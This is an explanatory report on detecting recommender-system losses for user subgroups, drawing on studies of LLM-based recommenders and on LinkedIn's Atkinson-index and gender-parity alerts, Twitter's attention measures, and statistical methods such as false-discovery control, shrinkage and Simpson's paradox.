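People belong to many groups at once, but the basic method allows only one each, so Acharya and colleagues trained separate models that grouped users by either taste or history length, and scored both on all the groups. On Retailrocket, grouping by history length helped niche shoppers more than grouping by taste, even though taste would be the natural choice for helping them. Their NDCG rose from 0.212 to 0.224 with history length and to 0.216 with taste. The same happened on MovieLens. It is hard to know in advance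 which grouping will work best, and training a model for every possible grouping would take a lot of computation.

Neither team tested the effect of putting users in the wrong groups, but a simple calculation illustrates it. Suppose 20 niche users have an error of 5 and 80 mainstream users have an error of 2. If the software mislabels ten users from each group, the average error is 3.5 in the group labelled niche and about 2.4 in the group labelled mainstream. The apparent gap is 1.1 instead of 3, so the weights shift more slowly. The extra weight also goes to ten mainstream users who don't need it and misses half of the niche users.

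Companies often have to guess characteristics such as age or ethnicity because users don't disclose them. It is easier to group users correctly by recorded behaviour, such as history length.

### Recommenders built on language models

Results from 2025 and 2026 are mixed on whether language models help users with short histories. The models might help because they start with some information about the items, but at least one new system shows the same pattern of better recommendations on average and worse ones for less active users.

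*Category-Anchored Large Language Models for Next POI Recommendation* (2026) describes a system that predicts the next place a person will visit. A language model predicts the type of place, such as a restaurant, and a separate component chooses a specific place by comparing candidates with the person's past visits. The table compares this system with GA-LLM, an earlier recommender built on a language model. Each pair of figures shows the percentage of visits for which the top recommendation was correct, first for GA-LLM and then for the new system.

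| Data | All visits | Inactive users | Normal users | Very active users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 39.2 → 41.4 | 33.7 → 32.7 | 44.2 → 47.5 | 41.3 → 42.6 |
| Tokyo | 34.8 → 36.0 | 32.8 → 28.8 | 35.1 → 36.1 | 34.8 → 40.9 |
| California and Nevada | 25.7 → 26.3 | 26.6 → 28.7 | 25.0 → 25.7 | 24.4 → 25.9 |

Accuracy fell for inactive users by one point in New York and four points in Tokyo, probably because the system had few past visits to compare with the candidates. In California and Nevada, accuracy rose more for inactive users than for anyone else. The overall figure averages over visits, so it gives active users more weight. The results don't include margins of error, so the loss in New York may be noise, but the loss in Tokyo is less likely to be.

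*Do We Really Need SFT?* (2025), another study of place recommendations, reports that language models further trained on visit records do well for normal and very active users but are less reliable for inactive ones. In New York, inactive users averaged only 1.9 recorded trips.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make a cleaner comparison in *A Reproducibility Study of Cold-Start Recommendation in Generative Recommenders*. They removed a tenth of users from the training data, then gave the models between one and ten of each removed user's past choices. Because these "new" users were chosen at random, any gap reflects the missing data and not a difference between kinds of people. The best generative recommenders, which produce an item's identifier piece by piece as a language model produces text, were still less accurate for new users than for known ones.

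New users nevertheless gained from the switch to a generative recommender. On Amazon toy purchases, replacing SASRec, a conventional sequential recommender, with OneRec, a generative one, raised recall over ten recommendations from 0.042 to 0.060 for new users and from 0.067 to 0.080 for known users. New users also gained more than known users on the other two datasets, which covered short videos and games. A larger underlying language model improved accuracy for both groups, but a gap remained between them.

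One design choice did produce a conflict between known and new users. A generative recommender can identify products by random numbers or by their titles. For toys, numbers gave better recall for known users (0.052 against 0.041), while titles gave better recall for new users (0.034 against 0.024). With new users at a tenth of the total, average recall is higher with numbers. The same pattern held for videos, but for games, titles were better for both groups.

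In an experiment at Comcast, a method that made recommendations worse on average made them better for a minority of viewers. *When LLM-Based User Profiling Adds Value in Production Streaming Recommendation* (Sabouri, Hamidian and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of summarising the histories of 10,000 viewers. One was a numerical average of the descriptions of everything a person had watched, and the other was a short profile written by a language model. With 100 recommendations, the written profiles lowered recall by 9% across all viewers but raised it by 9.5% for "explorers", the 18% of viewers who later watched only things that were new to them. With ten recommendations, overall recall fell by 31%, while the explorers' gain of 19% wasn't statistically significant. Comcast couldn't simply give explorers the written profiles, because the researchers identified explorers by what they went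 on to watch. Explorers tended to have shorter histories, which might help to predict who they are.

Whether language models need long histories seems to depend on the system and the test. *Do LLMs Understand Collaborative Signals?* (2025) found them more accurate for users with little history than for heavy users, while matrix factorisation did better for heavy users. However, some users with little history had only two or three films held back for testing, which may have affected the scores. *Reasoning to Rank* (2026) reports roughly stable accuracy across history lengths on musical instrument purchases. In its industrial data, however, accuracy on the same 100 test cases rose steadily as the researchers included more of each history.

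### Lists that change with a demographic cue

Many fairness tests of language-model recommenders add a detail such as the user's gender to a prompt and check whether the recommendations change, but don't measure accuracy for different groups. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems*, distinguish these tests from ones that measure whether the change makes recommendations less useful to someone. A different list isn't necessarily worse. For example, the list should change if a request for films mentions that the viewer is eight years old.

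In *Uncertainty and Fairness Awareness in LLM-Based Recommendation Systems*, Sah, Lian and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model since replaced by newer versions, for 25 songs or films that a fan of a given artist or director would like. They then added one of 31 descriptions of the fan, such as "a female" or "a Buddhist", and measured how much the new list overlapped with the original. Religion produced the largest differences in overlap. The test didn't use anyone's actual preferences, so it can't show who received worse recommendations.

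In *Fair on the Surface?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) gave six families of open models the real histories of people who had rated films, books or games, and changed only a sentence such as "The user is a woman". Most of the resulting changes in the recommendation lists were between 0.40 and 0.98, on a scale from 0 for identical lists to 1 for lists with nothing in common.

They also checked how many of the ten recommendations matched the genres in the person's history. When they changed the stated race, one model's film lists differed by 0.98, almost the maximum, but the share of films that matched differed by an average of only 0.17. This average ignores the direction of the difference, so it doesn't show which group did worse. The histories had no demographic information, so they used the same history for people of every race, age and gender.

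Rampisela measured accuracy by group for four open models on MovieLens, with and without users' sensitive attributes in the prompt. Including the attributes raised the worst-served group's score with all four models. With three of them, the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups widened because the best-served group gained more.

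## LinkedIn's measure of inequality in live experiments

LinkedIn runs thousands of A/B tests at once. Like most companies, it used to judge them mainly by their average effect. *Fairness through Experimentation* (Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues, 2020) describes a second number that LinkedIn began to calculate for every test. It measures how unequally an outcome, such as visits or job applications, is distributed among users.

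Saint-Jacques and colleagues at LinkedIn argue that an algorithm can treat men and women alike and still drive women away, because people react differently to the same product. They also worry about groups that nobody thinks to check. Many LinkedIn features work better for people with strong professional networks, so a new feature can easily widen the gap between well-connected and poorly connected members, which discrimination laws don't cover.

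LinkedIn also had a practical reason to use an inequality measure. Saint-Jacques told Kahn (2020), in *LinkedIn tries to improve equality across its site*, that the company had no data on ethnicity or religion for many of its members. An inequality measure needs only each user's outcome. If a change makes the outcomes of two large groups diverge, the measure will probably rise, even if nobody knows what the members of each group have in common.

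### The Atkinson index

LinkedIn chose the Atkinson index, which economists use to compare how countries distribute income. It is based on the "equally distributed equivalent", the equal amount per user that a decision-maker would consider as good as the actual unequal distribution. If this equivalent is E and the mean is m, the index is

A = 1 − E/m.

The index is 0 when everyone has the same amount, and it approaches 1 as the distribution becomes extremely unequal. An index of 0.1 means the decision-maker would give up 10% of the total to have the rest shared equally.

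The equivalent, E, depends on a parameter ε, which represents the decision-maker's aversion to inequality. To calculate E, each user's amount x is raised to the power 1 − ε, the results are averaged, and that average is raised to the power 1/(1 − ε). At ε = 0, E is the ordinary mean, and inequality doesn't affect it. At ε = 1, the formula would divide by zero, so E is defined as the geometric mean. As ε increases, users with the smallest amounts count for more.

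In the earlier example of 100 users, everyone starts with 10 useful recommendations a week, so the equivalent is 10 whatever the value of ε. After the update, 80 users have 11.5 and 20 have 7. At ε = 2, the calculation averages 1/x over the users, which gives 0.8/11.5 + 0.2/7 = 0.0981, and E is 1/0.0981, or 10.19. Other values of ε give different answers:

| ε | Equivalent before | Equivalent after | Index after |
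|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10.60 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10.41 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 10 | 10.19 | 0.039 |
| 3 | 10 | 9.94 | 0.063 |

The update is better for a decision-maker whose ε is below about 2.75 and worse for one whose ε is higher. But the index rises from 0 at every ε above 0, so a rise shows that inequality has grown, not that the update was a bad idea.

### Choosing how much inequality matters

LinkedIn's researchers suggest finding a decision-maker's ε through a hypothetical choice. A chief executive expects a million sessions (visits to the site) a week, with the busier half of users accounting for 95% of them. Engineers could reduce that share to 70%, but total sessions would fall. The smallest total the executive would accept determines ε.

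Someone who would accept no fewer than 900,000 sessions has an ε of about 0.22. That minimum falls to 476,000 at ε = 1 and to 226,000 at ε = 2. Few executives would give up half of their traffic to make it more equal, so a company that sets ε this way will probably choose a value well below 1. At ε = 0.22, the equivalent in the 100-user example rises from 10 to 10.56, almost as much as the mean, and the losses of the 20 users have little effect on it.

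High values also cause a technical problem, because at ε = 1 or above, a single user with an outcome of zero brings the equivalent down to zero and the index up to 1. Zeros are common on LinkedIn, since many members don't visit in a given week. When Saint-Jacques and colleagues checked their formula for the index's margin of error, they used values of ε from 0.01 to 0.99.

They interpret a rise of 0.01 in the index to mean that the decision-maker would rather lose 1% of sessions than launch the change. This is right only if the index starts near zero. If it starts at 0.5, a rise of 0.01 is equivalent to losing 2% of sessions, because E falls from 50% of the mean to 49%.

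The result also depends on who is in the test. Suppose three equally large groups average 1, 5 and 10 visits a week, and a company tests a feature only on the two busier groups, where it raises the middle group's visits from 5 to 8. At ε = 1, the index falls from 0.057 to 0.006 among the people in the test, but rises from 0.309 to 0.320 across all three groups because the least active group is now further below the average. LinkedIn therefore also estimated how each change would affect inequality across the whole site.

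### What the 2020 experiments found

Every month, LinkedIn calculated the index for all its experiments and picked out those with the largest effects in either direction. A central team then met the people who ran those experiments to find out whether they had intended the effect, and often they had not. If inequality had risen, the team usually recommended comparing groups, for example by country or network strength, to find where the gap had widened.

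The paper's main example is Instant Job Notifications, a feature that alerted active job seekers within minutes when a suitable job appeared. It raised job interactions by 8.96% and reduced inequality in engagement. Engagement rose by 6.72% among members with low "social capital" (the poorly connected) and by 2.66% among those with high social capital. LinkedIn multiplied these figures by a random number to keep the real ones confidential, so they reveal little about the size of the real effects. If LinkedIn used the same number throughout, the gain was about two and a half times as large for members with low social capital as for those with high social capital.

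LinkedIn measured social capital by how few of a member's contacts know each other, on the theory that a varied network brings more news of jobs. It compared the bottom and top fifths of members by this measure. Saint-Jacques and colleagues think the alerts helped the bottom fifth because these members were less likely to hear about openings from their contacts. Some people also hold back from applying when a job already has many applicants, and the alerts reached them before many others had applied. The team behind the feature later invested more in the same direction.

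A larger percentage gain can be a smaller absolute gain. If poorly connected members made 10 visits a month and well-connected ones made 30, these percentages would add 0.67 and 0.80 visits. The gap in visits would grow, but the Atkinson index would fall because it depends on ratios.

None of the changes described in the paper raised both the average and inequality. The closest was an attempt to promote one LinkedIn feature without harming the rest of the site. It had no negative effect on other features on average, but it made engagement more unequal, and LinkedIn eventually cancelled it. Saint-Jacques and colleagues say that changes with no average effect often affect some users, which is a good reason to check even routine changes. According to Kahn, LinkedIn applied the test to changes as small as a new background colour.

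Several other changes reduced inequality:

- New members who had previously received no notifications got one or two in their first week. Average engagement rose, mainly because of members who were at high risk of dropping off the site.
- Experiments on a version of the app for slow connections and older devices also raised average engagement.
- LinkedIn combined notifications for its most engaged members, so that 55 reactions to a post no longer produced 55 separate alerts.

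The last of these shows how inequality can fall without helping the least engaged members. It mainly affected the most engaged members, and the index can fall just because they visit less often.

Managers had to consider inequality but didn't have to reduce it. Saint-Jacques told Kahn that LinkedIn might go ahead with a change that helped prominent business leaders but put members with few connections at a disadvantage, after discussing the trade-off and looking for ways to soften it.

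### Alerts for differences between men and women

An inequality index can't show whether a change affected men and women differently. *Representation-Aware Experimentation* (Friedberg, Ambler and Saint-Jacques, 2022) describes a LinkedIn platform called Every Member that checked many experiments for such differences, using a statistic called deviation from equal representation (DER). The platform sent alerts about extreme results.

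To calculate it, divide each group's mean by the sum of all the groups' means to get its share, s. For k groups, the statistic is

D = k/(k − 1) × the sum of (s − 1/k)².

D is 0 when all the group means are equal and 1 when only one group has a nonzero mean. With two groups, it is the square of the difference between their shares. In the 100-user example, the group means after the update are 11.5 and 7, so the shares are 62% and 38%, and D rises from 0 to 0.059.

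Because D compares group means, a small group counts as much as a large one. If only two of the 100 users had dropped to 7 and the other 98 had risen to 11.5, D would still be 0.059, but the Atkinson index at ε = 1 would be 0.002, compared with 0.018 when 20 users lose out. An inequality index is better than a mean at exposing hidden losses, but it can still miss losses to a very small minority. To use D, however, someone has to choose the groups and know who belongs to them. At the time, LinkedIn's alerts compared only men and women.

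One alert concerned a major effort in 2021 to get members to visit more often. The effort consisted of over 100 experiments, in areas such as encouraging people to post and helping them build their networks. LinkedIn kept 2% of members out of all of them, known as a holdback, to measure the combined effect. Between October 22 and November 7, the changes significantly increased job views and page views but moved men and women further from parity.

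To find out which members accounted for the difference, Friedberg and colleagues used a causal tree, a method that repeatedly splits users into groups wherever the effect of a change differs most. They gave it 15 characteristics, including country, number of connections and how recently a member had been active. The difference was among dormant members, who hadn't used the site recently. The changes led dormant men to visit more often, and dormant women less often, than they would have otherwise. Active men and women gained about equally.

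This loss occurred in a live experiment while the overall figures rose. However, the changes covered much more than recommendations, so the result doesn't show that a recommender caused the loss.

The loss may also have been temporary. By January 2022, when LinkedIn had finished introducing the changes, the average gains were larger and the effect on parity had faded. The estimates still favoured men, but the margins of error for dormant men and women now overlapped. Friedberg and colleagues think later changes probably helped close the gap.

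### Connection suggestions for less active members

LinkedIn also changed People You May Know, which suggests members to connect with and had favoured the most active ones. VentureBeat reports that frequent visitors were overrepresented in its training data, so the system suggested them more often. They then received more invitations, and less connected people became even less likely to be suggested.

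LinkedIn first lowered the ranking of people who already had many unanswered invitations. Members sent 1% fewer invitations as a result, but visits by the people receiving them rose by 1%, since more of the invitations went to people who had few. It then adjusted the rankings to give qualified infrequent and frequent members equal representation. Infrequent members received 5.44% more invitations and made 4.8% more connections, without much effect on frequent members. Across all its changes to the feature, LinkedIn halved the number of people who got too many invitations.

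The company had expected some measures of engagement to fall, but overall engagement rose. These figures describe the people the system suggested to others. They don't measure whether infrequent members received better suggestions themselves.

### What an inequality index can miss

Suppose a second update to the 100-user service raises the 20 badly served users from 7 useful recommendations to 11.5 and cuts 20 others from 11.5 to 7. The service still has 80 users with 11.5 and 20 with 7, so the mean and the Atkinson index stay the same, although 20 people have lost 39% of their useful recommendations. The index also stays the same if everyone loses 30%, because it ignores changes of the same percentage for every user, but the mean would fall.

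The index can also rise when nobody is worse off, as it did when the middle group's visits rose from 5 to 8. So an alert is only a reason to check how each group's outcomes changed.

In *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness*, Ghosh, Lazovich and colleagues (2024) checked whether inequality among all users rises and falls with gaps between demographic groups. They used 269 million tweets from 2021 by about 175,000 Twitter users whom other researchers had matched to US voter records. For each day, they calculated how unequally likes and retweets were spread among these users, and how much the average number received differed by gender, race and age group.

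LinkedIn's inequality measure usually rose and fell with the gaps between groups. Its correlation with the average gap reached 0.61 for single characteristics and 0.78 for combinations such as age and gender, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The correlation was weaker for the gap between the best-off and worst-off groups, which matters more for finding a badly served minority.

Part of the stronger correlation may come from measuring the average gap as a number of likes and retweets. That number grows on any busy day, even if every group's engagement rises by the same percentage. The comparison of the best-off and worst-off groups uses a ratio, which an equal percentage rise doesn't change.

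Another limitation is that LinkedIn measured activity, which is only a rough guide to benefit. A notification can bring someone to the site without giving them anything useful, and a person who finds a job may stop visiting. If visits become more equal, LinkedIn might therefore have become more useful to people who rarely visit, or only better at getting their attention.

### Twitter's measures of attention

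Researchers at Twitter, now called X, tested a wider set of inequality measures, including the Atkinson index. In *Measuring Disparate Outcomes of Content Recommendation Algorithms with Distributional Inequality Metrics*, Lazovich, Belli and colleagues (2022) used them to study how unequally readers' attention was divided among over 100 million people who posted in August 2021. They counted a view when at least half of a tweet was visible for half a second.

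In a summary of the work, Lazovich (2022) reports that the top 1% of authors received almost 80% of all views. Their share was about 77% for tweets from accounts that readers already followed, and close to 99% for some kinds of suggested tweets from accounts they didn't follow. These suggestions concentrated attention even more, although they might have been expected to help unknown authors.

*Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, an outside study, reached a similar conclusion by comparing what people posted with what Twitter showed. The researchers found a Gini coefficient of 0.72 for the tweets published by accounts that participants followed, and 0.83 for those that appeared in participants' timelines.

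Both studies concern the people being recommended. A reader can get excellent recommendations from a few famous authors, so Twitter's figures can't show whether some readers were served worse than others. The figures also describe the system at one time, while LinkedIn could use its A/B tests to trace a rise in inequality to a particular change.

### Whether the companies still report these checks

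In June 2022, Lazovich wrote that Twitter was exploring ways to use the measures. That November, after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter dismissed almost the entire team responsible for them, according to former employees quoted by Gizmodo (2022). X doesn't appear to have published similar measurements since, although its reports to regulators may cover related checks.

LinkedIn still publishes fairness checks, but its recent papers focus on comparing groups. *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023) sets out a policy that recommendations should meet a minimum standard of quality for every demographic group. The policy applies to people viewing job recommendations and posts, among others. It is unclear whether the monthly review of inequality in A/B tests continues.

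*Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, June 2026) describes how LinkedIn compares ranking quality by race and ethnicity in the United States. Only about 6% of its US members have disclosed their race or ethnicity. For the rest, the software uses surname and location to estimate the probability that a person belongs to each of six groups. A person with a 70% probability of belonging to a group counts as 0.7 of a member. One team supplies the probabilities and another the recommendation results, and encryption prevents either from seeing the other's data about individuals.

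For job recommendations, LinkedIn found no statistically significant difference in NDCG between the six groups. The test excluded members in some states because of privacy laws, and every group scored less than 80% of the score on the system's full test data, so the members tested weren't typical of all users. The test also measures only gaps between groups, not losses, and uncertainty about who belongs to which group can make a gap look smaller.

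## Choosing user groups and telling real losses from noise

A slice is a subset of users for whom analysts calculate a metric separately. Comparing the old and new systems within each slice can uncover a loss that the overall average hides. But every slice is a smaller sample, and with enough slices, some will show a loss by chance. A careful comparison has five steps:

1. Choose the groups before seeing any results.
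2. Calculate the change between the old and new systems for each group.
3. Attach a margin of error to each change.
4. Correct for the number of comparisons.
5. Test any apparent loss again on new data.

Analysts should choose user groups before seeing the results, because afterwards they can almost always find some group that did badly. Group membership should also depend only on what users did before the test, because a new system can change behaviour and move people between groups. Suppose five viewers watch 20, 20, 12, 4 and 4 films a month, and a company calls anyone who watches at least 10 a heavy user. An update makes the third viewer watch 9 instead of 12. If the company sorts viewers by what they watch after the update, the average rises from 17.3 to 20 among heavy users and from 4 to 5.7 among light users, although nobody watched more.

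People also change groups without any update. In *Decoding ML Decision*, Yun, Liu and colleagues (2026) divided Meta users into four equal groups and counted how many had changed groups six months later. About 50% had moved when the groups were based on one measure of product use, compared with 6% when they were based on characteristics that Meta considered stable. An analyst who follows a group for months should therefore keep the original members.

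### How many users a small group needs

The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of users. Suppose an A/B test has a million users in each arm, and about half of them return the next month. The 95% margin of error for the difference in return rates is about 0.14 percentage points. A group that makes up 2% of users has 20,000 users in each arm, and its margin is 0.98 points, about seven times as large. Measuring the effect in this group as precisely as the overall effect would take a test with 100 million users instead of two million.

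A loss in a small group can be much larger per person than the average gain, and larger losses are easier to detect. This test would almost certainly detect a three-point fall in the group's return rate, but it would probably miss a half-point fall. On a service with 100 million users, a half-point fall would mean that 10,000 people in the group don't come back. A finding of "no significant difference" is therefore weak evidence that a small group is unharmed, unless the analyst also reports the margin of error.

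Slices in offline tests can be far smaller. *RouteRec* (Zhou, Kalmykov and Feng, 2026) tested whether software could choose the best of several recommenders for each request. The test hid one film for each of 500 MovieLens users and counted a hit if a recommender placed that film in its top ten. The baselines included SASRec, the sequential recommender, and BM25, a search formula that matches films' titles and genres to those the user watched recently.

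| Users | BM25 hits | SASRec hits |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 | 127 (25.4%) | 107 (21.4%) |
| 26 "cold" users | 6 (23.1%) | 7 (26.9%) |
| 18 "long-tail" users | 6 (33.3%) | 5 (27.8%) |

SASRec has the higher percentage for cold users and BM25 for the long-tail group ("long-tail" usually refers to unpopular items), but each gap amounts to one user. BM25 had 6 hits among 26 cold users, so its true hit rate for them could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 42%.

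Both recommenders ranked films for the same people, so the only evidence about which is better comes from users for whom one succeeded and the other failed. A standard test at the 5% level needs at least six such users to detect a difference, and with only six, all must favour the same recommender.

In the long-tail slice, the software that chose between recommenders scored 37.0%, compared with 33.3% for BM25. The difference equals two thirds of a user, averaged over three training runs. Zhou and colleagues say such small slices leave substantial uncertainty, and they don't conclude that their software works better for particular groups.

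### Forty comparisons

Comparing 20 groups on two metrics takes 40 comparisons. If an update affects nobody, each comparison still has a 5% chance of a false alarm at the usual significance level, so there will be two false alarms on average. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%.

In *False Discovery Rate Controlled Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Detection for Online Controlled Experiments*, Xie, Chen and Shi (2018) simulated 30 groups in which the change had no effect on anyone, and the usual test still detected an effect in three of them. They developed their methods for Snap, the company behind Snapchat, which has users in more than 200 countries. Testing each country separately would produce about ten false alarms even if a change had no effect anywhere.

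The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. With 40 comparisons, a result must reach the 0.125% level, which keeps the chance of any false alarm to 5% or less. But the correction also misses many real losses. If the usual test would detect a loss 80% of the time, the corrected test would detect it only about a third of the time.

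Xie and colleagues instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged groups that are false alarms. They use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which starts from each comparison's p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the change had no effect. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives the one at rank k a limit of k/m × q, where m is the number of comparisons and q is the acceptable false discovery rate. With 40 comparisons and a rate of 5%, the limit is k × 0.00125. Suppose these are the five smallest p-values and the other 35 are all above 0.05:

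| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.00125 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.0027 | 0.00250 | No |
| 3 | 0.0035 | 0.00375 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.0048 | 0.00500 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.0200 | 0.00625 | No |

The procedure finds the lowest row within its limit, here the fourth, and flags it and every row above it, including the second. Bonferroni would flag only the first row, and testing without correction would flag all five.

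The guarantee holds if the comparisons are independent or positively related in a particular way. Metrics for the same users, such as visits and viewing time, often overlap. *Treatment Effect Detection with Controlled FDR under Dependence for Large-Scale Experiments* (2021) addresses false-discovery control for dependent comparisons on a platform with thousands of metrics.

In one Snap experiment, Xie and colleagues accepted a false discovery rate of 20%. The effect of a new layout was below average in English-speaking countries and above average in others. Snap then realised that the layout favoured content in other languages and suppressed high-quality content in English. The test compared each country's effect with the average, so an analyst must also compare it with zero to establish a loss.

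Slicing can also help engineers fix a problem. When a metric fell in another Snap experiment, the decline came mainly from the users who viewed the most snaps (photo and video messages). Engineers looked at how the app loaded a large stack of snaps and found a serious performance problem.

### Why the worst-looking group is probably doing better than it seems

The group with the worst result has probably had some bad luck in addition to any real loss. If an update affects everyone equally and the company measures it in forty groups, each with 20,000 people per arm, the worst-looking group will, on average, appear to do about 1.1 points worse than the rest by chance alone.

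Shrinkage corrects for this by moving each group's estimate toward the overall effect, with the noisiest estimates moving furthest. The method goes back to a 1961 paper by James and Stein, which *Learning Across Experiments and Time* (2025), a paper on A/B testing, cites. The group's own result gets a weight of

B = τ²/(τ² + s²),

and the overall effect gets the remaining 1 − B. Here τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across groups, and s is the standard error of the group's estimate, about half of its 95% margin of error.

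Suppose returns rose by 0.3 points overall but fell by 1.2 points in a group containing 2% of users. The group's standard error is 0.5 points, and true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.5 points between groups. B is therefore 0.5, and the adjusted estimate is 0.5 × (−1.2) + 0.5 × 0.3 = −0.45 points. Its margin of error is about 0.7 points, so the update may not have hurt the group. For a group ten times as large, the same 1.2-point fall would be adjusted only to 1.06 points.

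This adjustment can understate real losses for people with unusual needs, because it relies on the assumption that small groups respond much like everyone else unless the data clearly show otherwise. It is safer to report both the adjusted and unadjusted estimates, then collect more data.

A second test rarely repeats a false alarm, because chance alone produces a significant fall only 2.5% of the time. But it can easily miss a real loss. If the true fall is 0.45 points, a second test of the same size would show a significant fall only about one time in seven. To detect the loss 80% of the time, the company would need nearly ten times as many users from the group.

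### When the mix of people differs

A large and significant difference can still mislead if the two sides of a comparison contain different mixes of people. This causes Simpson's paradox, which may explain the conflicting averages at eBay. In graduate admissions at Berkeley, for example, men had the higher admission rate overall because they tended to apply to departments that were easier to get into, but women had a slight advantage within departments.

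Prost, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Simpson's Paradox in Recommender Fairness*, found the same reversal in recommendations. They studied fairness to providers, the people whose items a system recommends, and not fairness to the users who receive the recommendations. In their example, a system ranks items from two groups of providers, Orange and Blue, for a frequent user and a casual user. The positions below reproduce its averages, counting only items that suit the user:

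| User | Positions of Orange items | Positions of Blue items |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 2, 3 | 1 |
| Casual | 8 | 6, 7 |
| Mean position | 4.3 | 4.7 |

Orange items rank below Blue items for each user but have a better average position overall, because most of the suitable Orange items are for the frequent user. The system predicts that user's tastes well enough to put suitable items near the top.

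In a real recommender, Prost and colleagues also found that items from one group of providers received less exposure than the other group's overall, but more after the researchers reweighted the data so that both groups' items faced a similar mix of users and requests. In 160 simulations, the overall gap differed from the true gap within users by an average of 4.0 percentage points, while the reweighted estimate differed by 0.9 points.

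Analysts who compare users can run into the same problem. Suppose a service has 10,000 users in each of two countries. Under the old system, 60% of users return in the first country and 20% in the second. A new system lowers both rates by 2 points, but the company gives it to 80% of users in the first country and only 20% in the second. The pooled return rate is then 50% with the new system and 28% with the old one, so the update appears to raise the return rate by 22 points even though it lowers the rate in both countries. Analysts can prevent this by giving the new system to the same share of users in every country, or by comparing the systems within each country before averaging.

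### Variation inside a group

Two groups can have similar averages even though many people in each get poor recommendations. Rampisela illustrates this with two hand-picked groups of 11 and 901 users, whose average NDCG scores were 0.546 and 0.471. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, was only 0.037 between the two groups but 0.446 across all 912 individuals.

The larger study behind this example, *Stairway to Fairness* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2025), found the same pattern after asking four language models to recommend films, music and jobs. With the most accurate film recommender, the Gini coefficient was 0.130 between 12 demographic groups and 0.705 between individuals. Dividing users by more characteristics generally widened the gaps between groups but barely changed the inequality within them. Demographics therefore explained little about who got poor recommendations.

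These figures probably exaggerate lasting differences between users. The most accurate film recommender placed none of the hidden films in its top ten for 62% of users, who therefore scored zero. Each user had only a few hidden films, so one lucky hit can change a score a lot. Testing the same users on several periods of their history would help separate those who are consistently badly served from those who were unlucky once.

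### Groups that intersect

An update can also harm a combination of groups without affecting the average of any single group. Suppose a service has equal numbers of users in four categories, and an update changes their useful recommendations per week as follows:

| Age | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | +1 | −1 |
| 35 and over | −1 | +1 |

The average change is zero for men, women, younger users and older users, even though half of all users lose out. Kearns and colleagues (2018), cited in *Fair Recommender Systems for Intersecting Groups* (Ling and Ziani, 2026), call this problem "fairness gerrymandering".

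G groups that users may or may not belong to can form up to 2ᴳ combinations, so eight groups can produce 256. Most will have few members. In *Stairway to Fairness*, combining degree, experience and field of study split 523 job seekers into 36 groups with a median size of seven, and the smallest had one member. With one model on the music data, the NDCG gap between the best-served and worst-served groups was 1.0, the largest possible. Such a gap almost certainly comes from tiny groups, and the smallest music group had one listener.

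Ling and Ziani studied how to serve intersecting groups, and their results also bear on how to measure such groups. They simulated recommenders that learned from users' ratings, either separately for each combination of groups or by pooling data from everyone who shared a group. The first simulation used the memberships of eight Goodreads book clubs and assumed that each person's tastes were the average of their clubs' tastes. Pooling generally worked better in this simulation, although one of the two pooling methods fell behind when the system recommended five books at a time.

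The second simulation used average ratings from BoardGameGeek, a board game site, for each combination of nine game themes. People's tastes didn't have to follow from the separate groups they belonged to, and learning separately was usually as good or better. The BoardGameGeek result is more informative about real users, because the Goodreads result partly follows from the assumption that tastes are determined by those separate groups.

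An analyst faces the same choice when estimating losses. For example, if an update affects young women much as it affects young people and women in general, pooling gives a more precise estimate for young women. But in the example above, pooling would hide their loss completely.

### Predicting the effect on each user

Analysts can also train models to predict how a change affects different people, without choosing the groups first. *A Large Scale Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation Framework and Its Applications* (Shi, Grotts and colleagues, 2025) describes how Snap does this for advertising. Snap trains one model on users who saw the ads and another on users who didn't, then estimates the effect on any user as the difference between the two models' predictions. In a test of a recommender, if the models predicted that a user had a 50% chance of returning under the old system and a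 44% chance under the new one, the estimated effect on that user would be a fall of 6 percentage points.

Nobody can check this estimate for an individual, because one person can't experience both versions at once. Snap instead ranks users by their predicted effects and checks whether the measured effect is larger among those near the top. The models used about 1,000 characteristics and data on hundreds of millions of users, but the choice of experiments still mattered. Snap excluded experiments with fewer than 10,000 users in the comparison group. It got the best results by also using only recent experiments with large effects. This raised the ranking score from 0.48 to 0.56, each with a margin of error of 0.06.

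These models can also estimate harm. Snap withheld certain ads from some users, then predicted how much each kind of ad reduced each person's engagement. The predictions ranked users about 20% better than a random order. Similar models could suggest which users a new recommender is likely to harm, although the predictions would need checking in a separate test.

Small groups are a problem here too, because a model with few examples of a group tends to rely on patterns from larger ones. *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2026) examines this at Booking.com, where a model predicted the effect of a marketing campaign. Some countries had fewer users in the training data, and the company's data on those users was also less useful for predicting the effect. A simple check is to compare the average prediction for each country with the effect that the A/B test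 measured there.

### Automatic searches

Software can also search for the groups most affected by a change, as LinkedIn's causal tree did when it found the loss among dormant women. *Learning Subgroups with Maximum Treatment Effects without Causal Heuristics* (2025) uses artificial data, where researchers know the right answer, to compare how well such methods, including causal trees, recover the affected group and estimate the effect. In real data, a search that tries thousands of groups will find some with large apparent effects even if there are no real ones. The usual safeguard is to search in one half of the data and measure the effect in the other.

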